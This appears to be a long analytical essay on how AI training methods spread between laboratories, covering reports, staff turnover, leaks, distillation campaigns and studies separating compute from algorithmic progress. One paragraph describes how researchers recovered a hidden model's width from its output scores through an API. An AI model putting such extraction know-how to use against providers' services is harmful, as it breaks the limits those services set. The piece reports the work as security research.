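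Small changes to an architecture are easy to copy once someone has published them. QK-Norm, which helped Marin stop its loss spikes, dates from 2023. Alibaba adopted it for Qwen3, and in a widely used code library, adding it to the code for Meta's Llama takes two new lines and changes to two others. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found that 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added to that library in 2025 take at least two of their three main components from another model's code, compared with 2 of 15 in 2023. But the library's maintainers began encouraging this kind of reuse around 2024, so the increase partly reflects how they write code.

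### What a report can't transfer

Readers of a typical report can't tell which of its ideas are worth copying. Türkoğlu studied a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled test, which compares models with and without the change at the same size, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 had no comparison. A laboratory that wants to reuse an untested idea has to test it or copy the whole design without knowing whether the idea helps. Earlier studies tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help there.

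Only one of the 40 reports disclosed the data mixture, the number of training tokens and the amount of compute used, and only four described more than one training run. Readers of the other 36 can't tell whether a second run would have given the same result. Türkoğlu found no clear trend in controlled testing over the years. Language models did the study's coding, and a third model settled 33 of the 73 claims because the first two disagreed or only one had listed the claim. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but a few errors would not change the conclusion that most claims lack a controlled test.

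Data is the most common omission from published methods. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* describes its reinforcement-learning questions in some detail, listing 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek has released only samples of these questions, and the published numbers seem inconsistent. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 distinct questions, more than twice the 88,000 listed. DeepSeek may have used a different set for R1-Zero, but outsiders can't check without the full data.

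Fully open models avoid this problem. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends using them where possible, and names Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo. It warns that openness doesn't guarantee sound conclusions, because researchers can still choose a poor test or misread its results.

Engineering skill is harder to write down. When Hugging Face began collecting R1's answers, the model fitted on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips but left enough memory for only eight requests at a time, because the answers averaged 6,000 tokens. The team doubled the chips to 32, which allowed 32 requests at once. It then found that chips sat idle waiting for the slowest answer in each batch, and fixed this by sending a new request whenever an old one finished. This took about a week, even though the team was only running a finished model. R1's paper could not have helped much,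 because the right arrangement depends on the hardware.

Researchers can now publish everything from a small experiment, and readers can repeat it for a few dollars. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1, comes with its code, settings, training logs and all 8,124 answers from its tests. Its full run cost $5.44 on one rented chip. Few university groups could afford to repeat R1's $294,000 of training, even if DeepSeek released every file behind it.

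## How unpublished methods reach rivals

Nobody has published a paper like R1's for the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but some of those companies' methods reach competitors anyway. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts in AI and security how this can happen. They concluded that methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, slides, messages and employees' memories. The researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal.

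### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who join a competitor can't legally take confidential files with them, but they can use their general knowledge, skill and experience, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out are not covered by trade-secret law. That boundary is hard to enforce in AI, where a particular model's learning-rate schedule may be a trade secret but a researcher's sense of which schedules fail is part of their experience.

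The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021 included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI. The group that later left OpenAI to found Thinking Machines Lab had averaged about three to four years there.

If 20 people know a method, and each stays for three and a half years on average and leaves at a random time, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is more than 99%. But both founding groups include only people who left, so they make turnover look faster than it is. DeepSeek's V4 report marks 10 of its nearly 300 contributors as having left the company, according to TechNode. If only 3% of staff leave in a year, the chance that at least one of the 20 leaves falls to 46%. Some of those who leave will keep quiet or work on something else,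 so a rival's chance of learning the method is even lower.

The value of a single hire is harder to estimate. Research on other industries has found that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from companies that already have it, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). For frontier AI, the closest thing to an estimate is a personal guess by Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research, in *How useful is the information you get* (2026). He guessed that access to one company's private information would be as useful as seeing now what he would otherwise learn over about the next 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave similar answers.

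Shlegeris was rating information that helps to make AI safe, not information that helps to build it. He also hears a lot of industry gossip already, so a less connected rival might gain more from a hire. But one person can't bring a whole team's knowledge. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who are used to working together.

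The law affects how soon a former employee can help a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a set period. British employers can still use them. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції* (2026), Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published a letter in September 2026 from 20 founders asking for an end to non-competes and long notice periods. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) reported that on 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation to stop non-competes from acting as a "drag on innovation". If a laboratory's lead lasts about six months, a 12-month clause keeps a researcher away from rivals until most of what they know is out of date. Without such clauses,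 DeepMind's methods could reach rivals as quickly as a Californian laboratory's.

Companies also increasingly bring trade-secret claims, because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI technology is scarce, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets, including source code for the Grok chatbot, from former xAI employees. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets or that Li disclosed any in a presentation during recruitment.

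Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued on 27 November. OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have joined it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). The dispute concerns plans for devices, so it reveals little about training methods. Neither lawsuit has established that a training method passed from one laboratory to another.

### Conversation and leaks

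The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in a casual conversation or a conference talk. They thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. An employee could reveal one of the fixes that stabilised DeepSeek's V4, capping certain values inside each expert subnetwork at 10, in a single sentence, but could not convey a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code that way.

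Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a spy seeking the laboratories' secrets didn't need an elaborate operation and could "just go to any SF party". In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also expected insider leaks and a culture of boasting to help spread AI capabilities.

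In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q* that could solve some mathematics problems. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, which grew out of that work. Rivals learned from the leak that OpenAI was making progress on reasoning, but they had to guess how. One popular guess combined tree search with process reward models, the two methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped for R1. There is no evidence that this guess led DeepSeek to try them, but a rival that believed it could have wasted months.

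Shlegeris was told that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. He also says that researchers occasionally tell him what seem to be important company secrets. If an outsider hears such things, competitors probably do too, but leaks that reach only competitors leave no public record.

### What a product reveals

Some methods are visible in the finished product. Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea outsiders easily notice. A training trick that makes a model only slightly better leaves no obvious sign.

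Outsiders can sometimes measure part of a hidden architecture exactly. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 with two small OpenAI models. At its last step, a language model holds a list h of d numbers and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W·h.

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is computed from only d numbers, where d is the width of the network. Once researchers have collected more than d lists, any further list is a combination of the earlier ones, so they can find d by counting how many are independent. Carlini's team found that d was 1,024 for one model and 2,048 for the other, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the method harder to use. The result did not reveal the number of layers, the data or anything else about the training.

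Prices offer rougher clues. A model does about two operations per active weight for each token, so one with 49 billion active weights, like V4-Pro, needs about 10¹⁷ operations for a million tokens. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about four minutes, which costs 14 cents at $2 an hour. If a competitor sells a million tokens at that price without losing money, its model probably doesn't use many more weights than V4-Pro, unless its chips are cheaper or more efficient. (Generating text makes poorer use of a chip than reading it, so the true cost is usually higher.)

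The same reasoning would have failed for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. According to *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), a Chinese technology-news article from 凤凰网科技, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% that June, after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close to matching o3 at a quarter of the price. A rival might have concluded that OpenAI had replaced o3 with a model a fifth of the size, but OpenAI said it was running the same model more efficiently.

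### Distillation

A competitor can learn more from a product by training its own model on the product's answers, a method called distillation. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

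DeepSeek's experiments give the best public estimate of how much distillation can transfer. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's answers scored about 26 points higher on the 2024 AIME than the same model after reinforcement learning alone, and only about seven points below R1. That is a large gain for a procedure that takes little compute, but the gain depended on access to R1's full reasoning and was measured on only one mathematics test. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

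Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can transfer the teacher's behaviour and worked solutions. The student can learn how to lay out a proof, when to check a calculation, how to plan a programming task and what tone to take with a user. It can't learn the teacher's architecture, optimizer or data mixture from those answers, or how the teacher's developers kept thousands of chips running. A company that distils Claude still needs a base model, which it must design and train itself or take from someone else.

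In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading, because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

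The alleged campaigns, at billions of tokens, were too small to replace pre-training but large enough to supply most of a company's fine-tuning data. Even 10 billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples, or about 3.6 billion tokens at the 6,000 that Hugging Face measured for a typical R1 answer.

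Some details of the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but mid-2025 is still too early for GPT-5. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to use. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model would have included some AI-generated text.

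When US officials raised the practice at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. Many American companies also defend distillation in general. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter on open-weight models, which called distillation a legitimate and common technique, 凤凰网科技 reported. OpenAI signed the letter within a day, although its own terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competitors.

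The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence on DeepSeek fits the second view better, because its attention design and training system could not have come from another model's answers. Distillation may still be the main reason for progress in particular skills, such as programming, where thousands of good worked solutions would save a company a lot of effort.

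Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had denied this a day earlier, according to 凤凰网科技, and said K3's gains came from an architecture it had developed itself and described in its technical reports. That explanation could be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on Claude's answers.

### Independent rediscovery

Even a perfectly kept secret doesn't stop someone else from having the same idea, as Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, learned with public-key cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked there, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, but he had no practical method. Three years later Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who knew number theory, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. In his method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and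 gives the product, n, to anyone who wants it. The sender encrypts a message M by computing the remainder when Mⁿ is divided by n, and only someone who knows the two primes can feasibly recover M.

GCHQ kept James Ellis and Clifford Cocks's work on public-key cryptography secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA, a method almost identical to Cocks's. Neither team knew about GCHQ's work, which the agency acknowledged only in 1997. Secrecy delayed the public method by about four years and credit for Cocks and Ellis by more than twenty, but it didn't prevent the rediscovery. The companies that later built internet security on RSA used the public version.

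The public researchers didn't know that anyone had succeeded. AI laboratories usually do know, because they can use a competitor's model. DeepSeek matched o1 four months after o1's release. But knowing that a solution exists doesn't guarantee finding it quickly. GCHQ's mathematicians had seen Ellis's proof and still took three years to find a working method.

The corrected scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 is probably an example of rediscovery in AI. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. If so, OpenAI didn't need DeepMind's paper to correct its own mistake, although most of the paper's readers did. But the two companies may not have found the correction separately, because Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's original experiments at first hand and researchers at the two companies talk to each other.

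In a simple model, five rivals work independently to rediscover a method, and each needs three years on average, with success equally likely at any moment. The first succeeds after about seven months on average (three years divided by five), but the last takes almost seven years. A laboratory may therefore lose its monopoly on a method long before the method becomes common knowledge.

### Which secrets last longest

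A secret should last longest if it is large, few people know it, and the finished product doesn't reveal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use these criteria to judge how exposed a method is, and estimate that some innovations keep their value for only weeks and others for years. The table applies the same criteria to the kinds of knowledge that laboratories withhold. The times in the last column are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

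| Kind of knowledge | Visible in the product? | Easy to pass on in conversation? | How long it probably stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | Yes | Yes | Until release, or less |
| Style and worked solutions | Yes, unless the company hides the reasoning | No, but distillation can copy them | Until soon after release |
| Small changes to design or settings | Rarely | Yes | Months |
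| Training infrastructure | Only through speed and price | In outline | Years, though new chips make parts of it obsolete |
| Failed experiments | No | One at a time | Years |
| Data mixture and filtering | Rarely | In outline | Years |

Training data probably stays secret longest. Even companies that release their weights and describe their architecture usually withhold their data, and a departing researcher can remember the main principles but not the contents of trillions of tokens. Shlegeris doubts that these secrets matter much, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having worse data. But he adds that distillation may make open-weight developers look closer to the frontier than their own methods would bring them.

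Public evidence is thinnest on staff moves and private conversations, because researchers can count departures but can't observe what people tell their new colleagues. On distillation, the American companies have records of suspicious requests and the Chinese companies know what they used for training, but outsiders can't inspect either. The known cases come mostly from lawsuits, officials and people willing to talk to journalists, so they probably overrepresent disputes between companies and miss the ordinary advice new employees give in meetings.

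## How much progress comes from compute, shared methods and private methods

Secrecy can slow the field only to the extent that progress depends on methods that others could have used. Much of that progress may depend on computing power instead. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and a company can buy more chips without knowing other laboratories' methods. If nearly all progress came from added computing power, it would hardly matter what DeepSeek publishes or OpenAI keeps secret.

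Researchers compare compute and methods on a single scale, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A laboratory that learns to reach the same score with half the compute has doubled its effective compute.

### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct attempt to separate compute, shared methods and private ones. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted the equation

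Y = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Y is the log-odds of the score, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The same step in log-odds changes the score less near 0% or 100%, which matches how test scores usually respond to compute. c is the training compute, equal to six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and β₀ is a constant.

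| Term | What it stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β·log₁₀(c) | Training compute | 0.79 log-odds for each tenfold increase |
| δ (period) | Methods that developers in general had by the time of release | Worth 7.5 times more compute by the last period |
| ν (developer) | Whatever a company does better across all its models | Worth up to 61 times more compute, compared with small developers |
| ε (model) | Everything else about a particular model | A 41-fold spread between efficient and inefficient models from the same company |

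The formula M = 10^(effect/β) converts an effect into a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so a developer in that period needed about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.692/0.789)) for a given score than a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023. By the same formula, Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9 times, but their margins of error are too wide to reliably distinguish either company from a small developer.

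Suppose a model scores 30%, which is −0.85 in log-odds. A 7.5-fold gain from shared methods adds 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5), or about 0.69, and lifts the score to 46%. The compute behind the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period. That adds 0.79 × log₁₀(5,000), or about 2.9, which on its own would lift the 30% model to 89%.

Mertens and colleagues do a similar calculation for the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The increase was 2.5 log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. The researchers attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

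Compute matters less for ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it explains 32% of the variation in performance, developer effects explain 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. The compute that major developers needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the fall. But the model that used the least compute, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger model, and the figure apparently excludes the compute used for the original.

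### Problems with the compute share

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends heavily on which two models are compared. The comparison starts well below the frontier, because Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, which had come out four months earlier. Over the 19 months it covers, fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by only about 13. At that rate, compute would have added 0.9 log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared methods.

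OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which its authors say is very uncertain. A year after GPT-4.5's release, Bengio and colleagues said only that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and more than half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

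Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the last top model, with a score of 73.2%. Compute still contributed more than shared methods, at +1.5 against +0.7. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 operations, the figure their formula gives when all 671 billion of V3's weights are counted. V3 uses only 37 billion weights per token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower.

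The correction reverses the result for this pair of models. V3 took only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which should have raised the score from 30% to about 41%. The rest of the rise to 73% is worth a roughly 50-fold increase in compute, and it must have come from better methods and data, including distillation. (V3 learned partly from an early version of DeepSeek's own reasoning model.)

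The same overcount probably explains why DeepSeek scored poorly compared with other developers. If the study overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model by the same factor as V3's, the company's efficiency factor would be about 40 instead of 2.3. Some of its earlier models used all their weights for every token, so the true figure is presumably between the two.

The estimate of shared progress also depends on which models and which test are used. Among only the larger models from major developers, the slope fell to 0.47 and the effect of the last period rose to 0.80, which implies a gain from shared methods of about 50-fold rather than 7.5-fold. That figure is very rough because the group has only 61 models, but these are the models closest to the frontier. Across the full range of developers, the shared gain on a harder mathematics test was 11-fold.

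Even with perfect data, these terms would not separate published methods from secret ones. The period effect includes secrets that leaked and ideas that several laboratories had independently. The developer effect includes distillation from other companies' models, better data and closer attention to the test. The developer effect is also a single number for the whole period, so a secret that gave one company a six-month lead would be counted partly in the model term and, once others had it, in the period term. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of its own, often worth about 1.2 times more compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Three improvements of 1.2 times and one of 2 times would together be worth about 3.5 times more compute.

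Some of the progress attributed to compute also depends on methods. OpenAI and DeepMind published scaling laws for dividing a larger compute budget between model size and training data. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that the main value of better model designs has been to make large amounts of compute usable at all, since long runs on big clusters tend to break in ways that small ones don't. For example, the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model kept spiking until the team changed its attention layers. A regression on finished models attributes the result to compute, even if the developers could not have used that much compute without published research.

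### Methods that work better at scale

Compute and methods may also be impossible to separate in principle. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing individual improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains over an older design gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements overlap.

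They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, which read text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the part of the loss that training can remove is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α, the gain from switching grows in proportion to C^(β/α − 1). With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, for instance, a budget a thousand times larger makes the gain four times larger.

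Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 compute budgets, around 10²² operations. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a gain of 352 times, and correcting OpenAI's mistaken rule for model size gives another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes a further factor of about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, which a student could afford, the total gain could be as small as a factor of 20.

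The two biggest gains in this account both came from open papers, Google's on the transformer and DeepMind's on the corrected rule. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers could only test methods they knew about, and they stopped at 2023.

If methods work this way, publication helps rich laboratories more than poor ones. A paper on a new architecture gives a small team a modest gain and a company with a thousand times the budget a large one. Small teams also can't easily find such methods themselves, because a method that will matter at scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. When a large laboratory doesn't disclose which ideas worked in a large training run, outsiders can't work this out on small machines. The first to lose out are the few competitors with enough chips to use the information.

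The evidence for this is limited at frontier scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying their results to frontier budgets means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. If new methods favoured large models, the benefit of compute should have grown over time. Mertens and colleagues found that it did grow over the period they studied, but not by a statistically significant amount.

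*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests another reason, which is that researchers may have developed methods for large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, a shortage of chips would not end progress in methods, since researchers could turn to ideas that suit the budgets they have. The paper also describes an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes a model ten times more capable. Raising A further does nothing until T grows, so in this case a laboratory short of chips would lose nothing if others stopped publishing.

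### Estimates that include reasoning models

The 809-model study left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because there was no good data on the compute they use while answering. The study also repeated the analysis with them included, and frontier progress then depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The omission matters because reasoning models already led the frontier before the study's data end in March 2025.

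OpenAI's next model also shows how much the study leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and used less training compute, because OpenAI chose a smaller model and expanded post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale, below the older o1 at 2.28, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier normally takes about a year to advance by the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

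Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute would have been needed to match the gain from the reasoning method. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores and pre-training compute of earlier GPT models, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Other tests and Anthropic's models gave figures between 1 and 100 times, with 10 as a central estimate. About half of the gain for Anthropic's models came from letting them write longer answers, which makes each use more expensive.

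The method behind a gain of that size was OpenAI's secret in September 2024 and was public by January 2025, when DeepSeek published the recipe for R1. Probably few methods have moved from private to shared so quickly, and whether an estimate counts reasoning as a private or a shared method will depend on when its data end.

Several groups have estimated the yearly gain from methods and data. The last column of the table shows the share of growth in effective compute that each estimate attributes to methods and data, if training compute grows fivefold a year. For a yearly gain of a factor of g, that share is ln g/(ln g + ln 5).

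| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Share from methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods only, without reasoning models | About 3.5 (7.5-fold in roughly 19 months) | 44% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks that models can complete, with post-training | 3.5 (2 to 37) | 44% (29–69%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests, with reasoning models | 6 (1 to 50) | 53% (0–71%) |
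| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, with post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 59% (30–71%) |

The central figures are all near one half, well above the 10–20% that the headline result for frontier models seems to leave. But they are not independent, since most use the same collection of compute estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, calculates its figure by subtracting the growth in compute from the growth in effective compute that longer tasks imply, so any error in the compute data directly affects the result. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, one of which implies a gain of 4 a year and another a gain of 20.

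MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 16× to 60× per year. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to match an existing level of capability. Copying a known result is easier than reaching it first, particularly with distillation, so these figures describe followers better than leaders.

None of these estimates separates published methods from private ones. An experiment in Dwarkesh's article comes closest, because it used only public material. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over the six years, better text had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. Together they improved efficiency by a factor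 of 1.57 a year, less than half the lowest estimate in the table.

Secret methods might account for some of the difference, but small models would show a gap even without them if many methods help only at large scale. The tests were also fairly easy, and small models probably benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones. If better text matters nearly as much at the frontier, the data that DeepSeek leaves out of its reports is one of the most valuable parts of its training recipe.

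### Catching up on a fixed budget

Private methods also affect how soon cheaper models reach a level that expensive ones have already passed. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper computing and from shared methods. Starting from the same effective compute C₀, after t years they have

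frontier: C₀·(h·a·i)^t, and fixed budget: C₀·(h·a)^t,

where h is the yearly improvement in hardware (about 1.36), a is the improvement in methods and data (2.8) and i is the growth in the frontier developer's spending (3.0). Effective compute then grows 11.4-fold a year at the frontier and 3.8-fold on the fixed budget. The cheaper developer needs about 1.8 years to get as far as the frontier developer does in one.

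Whether the trailing developer ever catches up depends on the measure. A test score can't exceed 100%, so the gap in scores eventually closes. If both developers start at 30% and gain 0.79 log-odds for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the frontier model is about 20 points ahead after four years (92% against 73%) and about five points ahead after eight. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the frontier developer's lead keeps growing.

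These figures assume that every improvement in methods reaches everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that private methods would slow the developer on a fixed budget, but argue that it still catches up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Suppose the frontier developer's own progress stays the same, but only half of each year's improvement in methods (on a logarithmic scale) reaches the developer on a fixed budget. By the paper's equations, that developer then needs three years instead of 1.8 to make one year of frontier progress, and after eight years it scores 80%, still 19 points behind the frontier developer. If nothing is shared and only hardware improves, it needs almost eight years to make one year of frontier progress.

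In the model, the frontier developer loses nothing when sharing stops, but in reality leading laboratories read other people's papers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that leading and trailing developers copy each other, so a method that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. It judges distillation to be the only shortcut that clearly favours developers with less compute, perhaps equivalent to having several times more compute but probably not ten times more.

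## Whether seeing others' results speeds discovery: evidence from contests, patents and genetics

Nobody can run the AI field twice, once with open publication and once with secrecy, to see which leads to faster progress. The best available evidence comes from other fields, where some people could see or use one another's results and others doing similar work could not.

### Contests with visible and hidden entries

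Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied how often people set new records on a task. They collected data on 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and AI benchmarks. In all nine areas, records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one usually took to arrive.

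They explain this pattern with a model in which a solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted sum of these scores. A radical attempt replaces every component with a random new one. An incremental attempt starts from the best solution so far and replaces one component. If the new component is better, the solution sets a record and the search moves on to the next component.

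If all attempts are radical, records soon become rare. The nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, since each of the n attempts is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58,

or about 7.5 after 1,000 attempts and 9.8 after 10,000.

Incremental attempts set far more records because the search keeps moving on to components that nobody has improved yet. Such a component has a single random score, which a new draw beats half the time. The chance that w draws all fail to beat it is 1/(w + 1), or 9% for ten draws and 1% for a hundred. Most components therefore improve quickly, but a few start with very high scores and hold up the search for a long time. If a share p of attempts is incremental, the number of records grows roughly as p·n/ln n. Ignoring constant factors, that gives about 72 records after 1,000 attempts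 when p is one half.

Openness should raise p, because people who can see the best solution can try to improve it. Those who can't see it have to refine a worse one of their own or attempt something radical.

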